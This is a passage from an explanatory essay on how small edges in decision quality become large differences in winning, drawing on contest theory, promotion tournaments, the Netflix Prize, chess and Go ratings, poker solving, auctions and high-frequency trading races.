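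The conflict can be sharper when the partners keep the money. Suppose the best plan for a joint venture earns $1,000, with $600 going to Ana and $400 to Ben. Another plan earns $980 and gives them $490 each. The second plan has a gap of 2%, but switching to it costs Ana $110 and gains Ben $90. Owners of power stations can face this problem when schedules with almost the same total cost pay them very different amounts. AI agents that bargain over a surplus they created together could face it too.

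If Ana can make a binding promise to pay Ben $100, they can adopt the first plan and end up with $500 each, which both prefer to $490. Without such a promise, Ben has reason to hold out for the plan that earns less in total. If the argument delays the venture and costs them more than $20, they would have been better off accepting the second plan at the start.

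## Contests: how a small edge becomes a large share of the prize

Ana and Ben could both gain from a better plan, but when two architects compete for one commission, anything that raises one's chance of winning lowers the other's. Economists describe such rivalries with a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates each rival's chance of winning from all the rivals' strengths or efforts.

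### Strength as a ratio or a difference

The most widely used formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how firms spend money to win favours from governments. If the two sides' strengths are x and y, the first side wins with probability

xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ).

When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each side's strength is its number of tickets. A side with 102 tickets against 100 wins 50.5% of the time. Higher values of r make the same edge more decisive, as these chances of winning show.

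| r | Edge of 0.1% | Edge of 2% | Edge of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 59.8% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 87.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The odds of winning are (x/y)ʳ, so for small edges the chance of winning depends approximately on the percentage edge times r. An edge of 0.1% at r = 20 gives about the same chance of winning as an edge of 2% at r = 1. As r grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, however small its edge. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives the example of an auction in which the highest bidder takes the entire prize.

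Hirshleifer's main proposal was a second formula, in which the chances depend on the difference between the two strengths:

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))).

Here k has the same role as r. If k is 0.04, a side with a strength of 102 wins 52.0% of the time against 100, and it would have the same chance with 12 against 10. With 1,020 against 1,000, it would win 69.0% of the time, although its edge is still 2%. But in Tullock's formula, multiplying both strengths by ten changes nothing. The chance of winning therefore can't be calculated from a percentage edge without knowing the form of the contest.

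The two formulas also differ in how they treat a side that makes no effort. In Tullock's ratio form, that side loses everything to any rival that makes some effort. In Hirshleifer's difference form, it still has a 1.8% chance against a rival with a strength of 100 when k is 0.04. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on uniform ground, where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective. He thought the difference form applied where the loser can retreat to a refuge, information is poor, or the winner tires. He saw the same distinction in lawsuits and political campaigns. In lobbying, a firm that makes no effort may still get a licence because the official hasn't read its rival's brochure.

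Neither formula supplies a value for r or k, which an analyst has to estimate from past results.

### The edge compared with the noise

The model of promotions in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) helps to explain why some contests are more decisive than others. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president of a company, though her skills cannot have tripled overnight. Lazear and Rosen explained this by treating the president's salary as a prize that gives junior employees a reason to develop their skills.

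In the model, each worker's output is the sum of skill and luck, and whoever produces more gets the prize, whatever the margin. Suppose one worker has an edge of Δ in skill. She loses only if her rival's luck exceeds hers by more than Δ. If each worker's luck is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. Her chance of winning is therefore

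Φ(Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The chance of winning depends on the ratio of the edge to the noise, σ. A contestant with an edge of 2 wins 55.6% of the time when σ is 10 and 92.1% of the time when σ is 1. With an edge of 0.2, the contestant also wins 92.1% of the time if σ is 0.1. The same formula produced the 91% and 61% chances of winning for the firm with the better plan when errors in cost estimates affected the bids.

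Luck that affects both workers equally doesn't change their ranking. Suppose σ is 10, but 99% of the variance comes from conditions both workers share, such as a recession. The independent part has a standard deviation of only 1, and a worker with an edge of 2 again wins 92.1% of the time. A small edge can therefore be decisive even when results swing widely from year to year. Repetition also averages out some of the noise, which is why a long chess match tests ability better than a single game.

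### When the prize is a market

Hirshleifer notes that a contest success function can also give each side's share of a divisible prize. Suppose 10,000 people each buy one of two equally priced recordings, and one recording is 2 points better in quality. Each listener's taste adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the appeal of each recording. The better recording sells about 5,560 copies if those amounts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and about 9,210 if the standard deviation is 1. Its share of sales is predictable because thousands of people choose independently, whereas a single judge could pick either recording.

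*The Economics of Superstars* (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) explains how small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income. Listeners don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and a singer can supply a million recordings with little more effort than a thousand. A slightly better singer can therefore take most of the market, whereas a slightly better dentist can treat only so many patients a day, and the rest go to someone else.

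Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the argument beyond entertainment in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). They argued that markets with a few huge prizes attract too many people, because each entrant considers his own chance of winning but not how his entry reduces everyone else's.

Rewards grow faster than quality in this way only if customers largely agree about who is best and the best seller can serve many of them cheaply. Adler (2005) reports in *Stardom and Talent* that economists do not agree on how talent relates to success in the arts. Rosen thought stars were more talented than other artists, though by much less than their success suggests. Adler argued in 1985 that people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the work with others who know it, so a lucky early lead could make a star of one among several equally talented artists. In that case, buyers' choices are not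 independent, and their individual tastes no longer average out.

### The end of the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a film rental company, offered $1 million for a program that could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. Contestants trained their programs on about 100 million ratings of one to five stars, then predicted another 2.8 million that Netflix kept secret. Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Its own system had an error of 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572.

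Sill (2010), who took part in the contest, writes in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* that progress became so hard that weeks or months could pass with no change at the top. Contestants counted improvements in basis points, each a reduction of 0.0001 in the error. One alliance offered newcomers a share of any prize in proportion to how much they improved its score, which made a basis point worth almost $7,000.

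By the final day, 26 July 2009, two alliances of former rivals had passed the target. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its winning entry 24 minutes before the contest closed, according to Netflix (2009). The Ensemble, which Sill had joined, submitted its last entry 20 minutes later, with four minutes left according to KDnuggets (2009).

Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, give the errors on the ratings that determined the prize as 0.856704 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and 0.856714 for The Ensemble. The difference was 0.00001, a tenth of a basis point, or about 0.001% of the error. The rules counted only four decimal places, so the teams tied at 0.8567, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won $1 million because it had submitted its entry earlier. The Ensemble received nothing. At almost $7,000 per basis point, the difference would have been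 worth about $700.

That difference was too small to establish which program was better. Netflix had split the secret ratings at random into two halves, one for deciding the prize and the other for a public leaderboard. The Ensemble was ahead on the leaderboard half, with an error of 0.8553 against 0.8554. A member of The Ensemble called the result "essentially a tie" in a comment on a researcher's blog post, *Netflix finishes (and starts)*. He wrote that the team's usual daily improvement had been ten times the final difference.

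Both programs may also have been close to the best possible. Feuerverger and colleagues judged that a 10% improvement was near the limit for these data, in part because people don't rate films consistently. If so, no rival could have predicted ratings much better than The Ensemble did, but The Ensemble still received nothing because the whole prize went to one team.

The blog post suggests dividing such prizes among the leading teams, with shares that shrink exponentially as a team's score falls behind the winner's. This is Hirshleifer's difference form applied to prize shares. The rule would have given the two teams almost equal amounts unless the decay rate k were enormous.

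### How often the most skilled contestant wins

When rivals are this close, luck can matter more than any edge, and it matters more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose 100 people compete under Tullock's formula with r = 100, and one has a 2% edge over the other 99, who are equal. She is about seven times as likely to win as any particular rival, but her chance of winning is only 6.8%.

Frank simulated much larger contests for his book *Success and Luck* (2016). Each contestant received random scores between 0 and 100 for ability, effort and luck. In one version, luck counted for 2% of the result, and ability and effort for 49% each. With 100,000 contestants, the winners had an average luck score of about 90. In about 78% of the contests, the winner did not have the highest combined score for ability and effort. When so many people compete, several will be nearly as good as the best, and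 one of them will probably have better luck. With 1,000 contestants and the same rules, the most skilled one would win about three-quarters of the time.

In these contests, luck mostly determines which of several almost equally good contestants wins. Under Frank's rules, the winner's combined score for ability and effort would average about 99.6, compared with 99.8 for the best contestant. A tiny edge over the nearest rival is therefore worth little in a large field, but a contestant three points behind the best has no chance of winning, because luck can add at most two points.

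The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls a related effect the *paradox of skill*. As contestants improve and their abilities converge, luck explains more of the difference in their results. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 10 among contestants, and luck, which is independent of skill, has a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so luck accounts for 20% of the variance in results. If better training raises everyone's skill and narrows its standard deviation to 2, luck accounts for 25/29, or 86%.

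Skill still matters after this change. A contestant who missed the training and is now 20 points below average would beat an average rival only about 0.2% of the time. A contestant with a one-point edge over a rival wins 55.6% of the time before and after the training, because that chance depends on the noise and not on how widely skill varies. But large edges become rarer, and small ones move a contestant further up the ranking. Among 1,000 contestants, one extra point of skill would move someone in the middle past about 40 others before the training and about 190 after it.

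### Giving up or trying harder

So far the rivals' strengths have been fixed, but people who know they are ahead or behind may change how hard they work. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a little more effort raises a worker's pay only if it changes who wins, which is most likely when the rivals are equal. An edge of 2 reduces the return to extra effort by 1% when σ is 10 but by 63% when σ is 1. If both workers know about an edge that is large relative to the noise, the favourite can relax and the weaker one has little reason to continue. When σ is 1, the employer would need to make the gap between the winner's and loser's pay about 2.7 times as large to get the same effort from them as from equal rivals. Lazear and Rosen add that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

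A disadvantage can also make someone try harder if a single large effort would remove it. Suppose the prize is $100, σ is 1, and the weaker contestant is 2 points behind. She has a 7.9% chance of winning, which is worth $7.90. If she spends $20 to draw level, her chance rises to 50%, which is worth $50, or $30 after the cost.

But the favourite may see her spending and respond. If he also spends $20, he restores his lead and raises his chance from 50% to 92.1%, which is worth the money. She is then back to a 7.9% chance and has lost $20. If she expects this response, she does better to give up at the start. In a noisier contest, with σ at 10, she would have no reason to spend the money even if he did nothing, because drawing level would raise her chance only from 44.4% to 50%.

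Hirshleifer found a similar switch when two sides value a prize differently. In the difference form, the side that values the prize less raises its effort as its rival does, until the rival's effort passes a critical level. It then stops altogether, because it keeps some chance of winning even if it spends nothing. In his numerical example, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 and has a 93% chance of winning, while the second spends nothing. If they value the prize almost equally, neither side is certain to give up, and at least one varies its effort at random. In Tullock's form, neither side ever gives up, because a side that spent nothing would lose to a rival that made even the smallest effort.

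Organisers can keep a known edge from discouraging effort by giving the weaker contestant a head start. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a head start equal to the full difference in skill would make the contest even. But stronger contestants would then prefer to compete only against each other, since they would lose their advantage without being paid for it. When the difference in skill is small, both types are willing to compete together at a head start of half that difference.

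## Chess, Go and poker: from decision quality per move to winning

Chess offers direct evidence of how better decisions affect the chance of winning, because a computer can grade every move and researchers can compare the grades with the results. *Complexity no Bar to AI* claims that in games like chess, a slight advantage in choosing each move leads to "almost certain victory".

### Grading a move

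Chess programs (engines) evaluate positions in pawns. An evaluation of +1 means the player's position is about as good as being one pawn ahead. If the best move would keep a player at +0.50 but the player chooses one that leaves +0.30, that move loses 20 centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A player's *average centipawn loss* is the mean of these losses over many moves. It is an optimality gap per decision, although the engine can only estimate what the best move is worth.

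The same loss matters more in some positions than in others. In 2007 Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan compared material advantages with results in 405,460 computer games. Their curve, described in Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, is

W = 1/(1 + 10^(−P/4)),

where P is the advantage in pawns and W is the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. The first pawn of advantage raises the expected score from 50% to 64%, but the seventh raises it only from 96.9% to 98.3%.

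*Expected-score loss* measures how far a move lowers W. On this curve, a drop from +0.50 to +0.30 lowers W by 2.8 percentage points, while a drop from +6.50 to +6.30 lowers it by 0.3. The curve depends on who is playing. As Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* points out, grandmasters in slow games convert a 1.5-pawn advantage into a win much more often than club players in fast games.

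### What a rating difference predicts

An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, chosen so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. If the ratings are A and B, the first player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)).

A rating advantage of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points give 76%, and 400 points give 91%. On Fischer and Kannan's curve, being a pawn ahead of an equal opponent therefore gives the same expected score as a 100-point rating advantage. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) treats 200 points as one class of skill and counts eleven classes between an adult beginner and a world champion.

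Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the Elo formula against a database of about 2.1 million games and found it largely accurate. The formula leaves out the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points, or an expected score of 55% between equals. When the ratings are far apart, the weaker player scores slightly more than the formula predicts, whereas among engines the stronger side scores more than predicted.

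### How much better the moves of strong players are

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth used the engine Rybka 3 to grade more than 6,000 tournament games between players with nearly equal ratings. They skipped the first eight moves of each game and any position in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. They also scaled down errors in lopsided positions, because players tend to make larger errors there. The table below gives their results for 2006 to 2009, with a last column calculated from the Elo formula.

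| Rating | Average error per move, in scaled pawns | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Expected score against a player rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.056 | 56.3% | 50% |
| 2600 | 0.064 | 54.2% | 36% |
| 2400 | 0.074 | 51.8% | 15% |
| 2200 | 0.092 | 48.3% | 5% |
| 2000 | 0.115 | 46.1% | 2% |
| 1600 | 0.137 | 42.9% | 0.2% |

A chess player rated 2700 chooses the engine's preferred move about one more time in every 48 moves than a player rated 2600, and loses 0.008 pawns less per move. That is enough for an expected score of 64% against the 2600-rated player. Against a player rated 2000, the 2700-rated player has an edge of 0.059 pawns per move, which is enough for an expected score of 98%.

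Later data give similar results. For the 2024 Chess Olympiad, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+* fits a straight line on which 100 rating points correspond to 0.011 of a pawn per move. The line in Regan's *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012) gives 0.0065. An advantage of 0.01 of a pawn per move therefore corresponds to about 90 rating points on the first line and 154 on the second, or expected scores of 63% and 71%. The lines come from different engines and games, so the conversion is approximate.

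The pattern extends to weaker players. Lichess' *Do Stronger Players Play More Accurately?* sampled 35,000 ten-minute games from March 2025 between opponents rated less than 50 points apart, spread evenly across ratings from 400 to 2600. Average precision rose with rating over the whole range. *Expected Human Performance Behavior in Chess Using Centipawn Loss Analysis* (Leite and de Oliveira, 2023) followed ten grandmasters through more than 7,800 games as they climbed from about 2200 to 2700. Both their average centipawn loss and its standard deviation tracked their ratings with a correlation above 0.98, so the players became more consistent as well as more accurate.

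All these grades depend on the engine. At the depth Regan and Haworth used, Rybka 3 played at a level of about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players it was grading, so some of their apparent errors may have been the engine's own. The Lichess study also searched to a depth of only 13 half-moves, though with a much newer engine, Stockfish 17.1. In ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, ten programs give the same position from a 1914 game values from −0.35 to +0.20. Independent errors of this kind average out over thousands of moves, but a bias towards one style of play would not.

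Accuracy also depends on how difficult the positions are. Chess Engine Lab rates a game by the percentage of grandmaster games that were less accurate. Blübaum's figure was 69.7 when he drew with Sindarov in the 2026 Candidates tournament, but the game finished with a long, level ending in which good moves were easy to find. His figure for the first 32 moves alone was 21.7.

### Adding up the moves

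A simple model shows how a small edge could build up. Suppose the better player gains an average of δ on the opponent with each move, and random variation with a standard deviation of σ affects each move independently. After n moves, the expected lead is nδ. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the lead is σ√n, and the better player is ahead with probability

Φ(δ√n/σ),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the model of promotions.

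If δ/σ is 0.1, the better player has a 54% chance of being ahead after one move, 74% after 40 moves and 98% after 400. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the noise grows with the square root of that number, so a player with half the edge needs four times as many moves to reach the same chance of being ahead.

We can use Regan and Haworth's data to check the model roughly. We choose σ so that the model gives a 2700-rated player 64% against a 2600-rated player, as the Elo formula does. With the same σ, the model gives the 2700-rated player 79% against a player rated 2400, compared with 85% from the Elo formula. Both give 95% against a player rated 2200. Against one rated 2000, the model gives 99.6% and the formula 98.3%. The model is therefore a fair approximation, even though the measured errors come from games between evenly matched players.

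But it does not make victory almost certain in a single game. Regan estimates that a professional game has about 30 important decisions, which makes the 2700 player's edge over the 2600 player about 0.065 of σ per move. In the model, the 2700 player then needs about 930 moves, or 31 games, to have a 98% chance of being ahead, and more if errors tend to cluster. Regan and Haworth also assume independent moves, but they acknowledge that a player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan. A bad plan can spoil several moves at once.

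### From one game to a match

The rating difference is much larger in the example that *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and in 2016 the engine Komodo had a rating of 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94, which the essay treats as its chance of winning each game. In a best-of-five match, the winner needs three victories and can lose up to two games on the way. With p = 0.94 and q = 0.06, Komodo's chance of winning the match is

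p³(1 + 3q + 6q²) = 0.998.

It would lose about one match in 500.

Each draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.94 need not mean a 94% chance of winning. Komodo could also reach 0.94 by winning 88% of its games and drawing the other 12%. It would then fail to win a five-game match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Ignoring draws in this example may therefore understate the favourite's advantage. For a given expected score, replacing some wins and losses with draws makes the result depend less on luck.

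Between close rivals, draws can leave a match undecided. Suppose one player has an expected score of 55% per game. If no games are drawn, that player wins a best-of-five match 59% of the time. If 80% of games are drawn, the player wins 15% of games and loses 5%. After five games, the player leads in 47% of matches, trails in 12% and ties in 41%. With this many draws, the better player is much less likely to lose in five games, but the value of the edge depends heavily on how the organisers break ties.

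The rating difference between Komodo and Carlsen is less certain than the rest of the example, because human and engine ratings come from separate pools of players. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that plays without searching ahead and reached grandmaster level on Lichess, but only against humans. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the rating of such a network can differ by about 600 points between human and engine pools, which is more than the difference between Komodo and Carlsen.

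The match calculation also assumes that players learn nothing from one game that helps them in the next. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* warns that opponents might find weaknesses in its network by playing it repeatedly, because the network always makes the same move in the same position.

### Predicting moves and winning at Go

*Complexity no Bar to AI* also cites the Go program AlphaGo as evidence that small improvements per move have large effects. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted 57.0% of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups. They reported that small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in playing strength.

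AlphaGo's developers tested several versions of its network against the one it used in its matches, which had an accuracy of 55.4%. In one test, the networks chose moves by themselves. In the other, each network guided AlphaGo's search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move.

| Prediction accuracy | Games won without search | Games won with search | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
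| 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 milliseconds |
| 55.4% (match version) | 50% | 50% | 4.8 milliseconds |
| 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 milliseconds |
| 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 milliseconds |

Without search, an increase in accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9% raised the share of wins from 36% to 67%, a difference of more than 200 Elo points. With search, the same increase made almost no difference. The most accurate version lost 95% of its games with search, because it was so slow that AlphaGo could examine far fewer positions. A small gain in the quality of each evaluation can make the final decision worse if the extra time would have been better spent examining more positions.

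Higher accuracy did not always help without search, either. One version that received less information about each position reached 55.8% accuracy but won only 42% of its games against the match version.

Predicting expert moves also differs from finding the best moves, because experts make mistakes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared a network trained on human games with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. The human-trained network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Combining two networks into one also made move predictions slightly less accurate but raised the program's rating by about 600 Elo points, partly because the combined network was faster and judged positions better.

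Chess programs also show a difference between measured skill and winning. *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained several versions of a chess network that does not search. The version that was best at tactical puzzles solved 94.9% of them, about one percentage point more than the original, but was no better at winning games. Another version solved 83.1% of the puzzles and lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original.

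Search improves play more reliably, although its returns can diminish. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 when its network chose moves directly and 5,185 when it searched. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), search raised a chess program's rating from 1,658 to 3,251. The last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move, added only 137 points, for an expected score of 69% against the version with less search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that each doubling of search added roughly the same number of rating points for the Go program KataGo.

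### Errors that cost nothing

The √n model treats every small error as a small loss, which is not how errors work in chess against a perfect opponent. Both players can see the whole board and no dice are involved, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. A move that leaves this result unchanged loses nothing against perfect play, even if an engine marks it down by 30 centipawns, while a move that turns a draw into a loss gives up half a point.

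Computers have worked out these results exactly for endgames with up to seven pieces. In most other positions nobody knows them, and an evaluation of +0.30 partly reflects how likely the opponent is to make a mistake.

Chess Engine Lab discusses three games in which errors decided the result in different ways. In the twelfth game of the 2024 world championship, Ding slowly built an advantage against Gukesh, who made several inaccuracies but no big mistake. In the 2026 Candidates, Wei lost to Caruana in 19 moves after two big mistakes. In the same tournament, Sindarov built a winning advantage against Blübaum over several moves, then lost it with one mistake and had to settle for a draw.

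Ding's win resembles the √n model, but if the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, one move by Gukesh must have turned a drawn position into a lost one. His earlier inaccuracies made that mistake more likely by leaving him in positions where fewer moves held the draw.

The *drawing margin* is the range of errors a player can make and still draw. This slack reduces the value of an edge as both players improve. Suppose each game lasts 40 moves. On each move, the weaker player has a 2% chance of making a mistake that loses the game and the stronger player has a 1% chance, with simultaneous mistakes cancelling out. The stronger player wins 47% of games, draws 30% and loses 23%, for an expected score of 62%. If training makes both players ten times less likely to err, the stronger player still makes half as many mistakes as the weaker one, but 89% of games are draws and the stronger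 player's expected score falls to 52%.

The margin also limits the rating that perfect play can reach. Regan observes that if a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against an opponent, that opponent can be rated no higher than about 3600, because scoring 1% of the points corresponds to a rating difference of about 800. If the player could draw one game in five, even a perfect opponent would be rated only about 3180. Extending the line that relates errors to ratings is a less reliable way to estimate this ceiling. Regan's 2012 line reaches zero error at 3571, but the line for the 2024 Olympiad reaches it at about 3190.

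Stronger players draw more often. In Berg's data, equally rated human players drew between 35% and 55% of their games, depending on their level. Among equally rated engines, the draw rate ranged from 46% to 84% in nearly 100,000 games played up to about 2020. If two engines draw 84% of their games, the better one can score at most 58%, even if it never loses. Its rating can be at most about 56 points higher, however much better its analysis is.

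Correspondence chess comes even closer to the limit. Players have days to consider each move and may consult engines. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws.

Organisers of engine championships reduce draws and reveal small differences in ability by starting games from unbalanced openings, in which one side has a clear advantage close to the boundary between a draw and a win. A small error there can change the result, whereas from the normal starting position both engines could make several such errors and still draw. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefits from the bias. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one wins the two-game match by 1½ points to ½.

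Go had no drawing margin under the rules used for AlphaGo, because White received 7½ points as compensation for moving second, and the half point ruled out a tie. A player who is ahead can still make some errors and win, but when the scores are close, a single point can decide the game. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master, which implies an expected score of 87%, and won their 100-game match 89 to 11.

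### A poker strategy that is almost impossible to beat

Poker involves far more luck than chess, and a good player must also hide information by varying how they play a hand. The quality of a single move therefore depends on what the player would have done with other cards, so researchers grade the whole strategy. They measure its *exploitability*, the average amount per hand it would lose to an opponent who knew it and countered it perfectly. The two players take turns as dealer so that neither benefits from position. No opponent can then expect to profit from a perfect strategy, so its exploitability is zero.

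*Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that plays a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Its exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it per hand, was only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that begin each hand). If the big blind were $10, that would be about one cent per hand.

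The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, roughly 5,000 times a perfect opponent's edge. "Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" illustrates how small that edge is with the example of someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A perfect opponent could expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over that time, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. The √n model gives the opponent a 94% chance of finishing ahead, just short of the 95% confidence the paper requires to tell the strategy from a perfect one. The paper therefore calls the game essentially solved.

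The gap is still worth money to someone who can play enough hands. At $10 a big blind, the perfect opponent would expect to win about $600,000 over the 70 years. But the edge on each hand is so small that it takes a lifetime of play for the accumulated winnings to outweigh luck.

Low exploitability limits how much a player can lose, but it does not maximize what the player wins from weaker opponents. In poker, a player can win more from an opponent who folds too often by bluffing more, but the extra bluffing creates a weakness that someone else can exploit. A high Elo rating reflects results against the opponents a program has played and does not limit its losses to others. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to opponents built specifically to beat them.

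## Auctions, pricing and trading

A perfect poker player would probably finish ahead of the near-optimal program after a lifetime of play, but would win only about a cent a hand. A firm with slightly lower costs than its rival can be in a similar position.

Suppose two suppliers can make the same steel, one for 98 a tonne and the other for 100, and a buyer will order a tonne from whichever charges less. The lower-cost supplier can charge 99.99, which its rival cannot match without losing money, so it wins the whole order and earns 1.99. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, so both suppliers do best to bid their true costs. The lower-cost supplier wins again, receives 100 and earns 2.

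A supplier with costs of 99.9 would still win the whole contract against a rival with costs of 100, but it would earn only 0.1. The Netflix Prize paid $1 million however narrow the victory, whereas in price competition the winner earns roughly its cost advantage. If the cheaper supplier's costs were 98 or lower, the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own costs to 98, because the buyer would get all the benefit.

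A supplier can gain more than its cost advantage when winning one contract helps it with the next. Suppose two suppliers can produce a tonne for 98 and 100, and the buyer needs one tonne this year and another next year, when changing supplier would cost it 10. If the cheaper supplier wins the first contract at 100, it can charge 110 for the second. Its total profit is 2 + 12 = 14, compared with 4 if changing supplier cost nothing. But if everyone foresees this, the rival will accept a loss of 8 on the first contract, because it could earn 8 on the second as the existing supplier. A buyer that compares total prices over both years will then pay the cheaper supplier only 90 for the first tonne and 110 for the second, reducing the supplier's total profit to 4. Lock-in is most valuable when rivals do not anticipate it or cannot afford the early losses. The profits are the same if there is no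 cost to changing supplier but winning the first contract lowers the winner's costs by 10 through experience or larger scale.

Capacity limits also raise profits, but for both suppliers. Suppose the buyer needs 100 tonnes, each supplier can make only 40, and the next cheapest source costs 130 a tonne. Both suppliers can then charge 130 and sell all they make. Their profits are 32 and 30 a tonne, so the cost advantage is still worth 2 a tonne, but it no longer determines who gets the business.

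### The winner's curse

These suppliers know their costs. When bidders have to estimate the value of what they are buying, the winner is often the one who overestimated it the most.

Suppose ten companies bid for the right to drill in an oil field that is worth 100 to each of them. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, so the highest estimate will average about 115. If every company bids its own estimate and the winner pays the second-highest bid, the price will average about 110, and the winner will lose about 10 on average. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. It has the same statistical cause as the optimiser's curse, but a planner who picks the plan with the highest estimate may still have made the best choice, while the winner of this auction would have been better off losing.

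A careful bidder therefore asks what the field is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest. Without other information about the value, it should subtract about 15 from its estimate. With 30 bidders it should subtract about 20, and with three, about 8.

A company with less accurate estimates is also more likely to have the highest one. If one company's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the other nine still have 10, that company will have the highest estimate about 24% of the time, compared with about 8% for each of its rivals.

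### Speed races on stock exchanges

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that the design of financial exchanges causes a costly competition over tiny advantages in speed. Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and process new messages one at a time in order of arrival. All 13 American stock exchanges used this design in 2020, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020).

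Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when a price change in another market raises the share's value to £10.02. The firm and five other fast traders see the change at the same time. The firm tries to cancel its offer, and the others try to buy at the old price. If each of the six messages is equally likely to arrive first, the firm fails to cancel five times out of six and loses 2p each time it fails. One of the buyers can make this profit even if all six firms react at the same instant, because the exchange has to put one message first.

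Budish and colleagues call this *latency arbitrage*, where latency is the delay before a trader's message takes effect. Firms that post offers need to cover their losses from it, so they leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and other investors pay more to trade.

Ordinary market data omit failed attempts, so they cannot show how common these races are. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for the 350 largest listed companies, about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days from August to October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

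The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Even a lead this small usually held, since random delays in the exchange's computers put a slightly later message ahead in only about 4% of races.

Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so they won so often partly because they entered so many races. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted only 42% of the offers that racers took, so much of the racing consisted of these firms trading against the outdated offers of others.

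The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winning trade showed a loss one second later. But total race profits amounted to 0.0053% of the value of trading outside races, or £53 on trades worth £1 million. Traders paid a little over 0.03% to trade immediately, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut this cost by 17%. They estimate race profits at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure assumes that the relationship between race profits and trading volume in London also holds elsewhere.

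Aquilina and colleagues find some support both for a lobbyist for high-frequency traders who called widespread latency arbitrage a myth and for the writer Michael Lewis, who called the market rigged. Latency arbitrage costs ordinary savers too little to matter, but the cost to large investors is significant, and the practice brings in billions of dollars a year for a few trading firms and others in the speed race.

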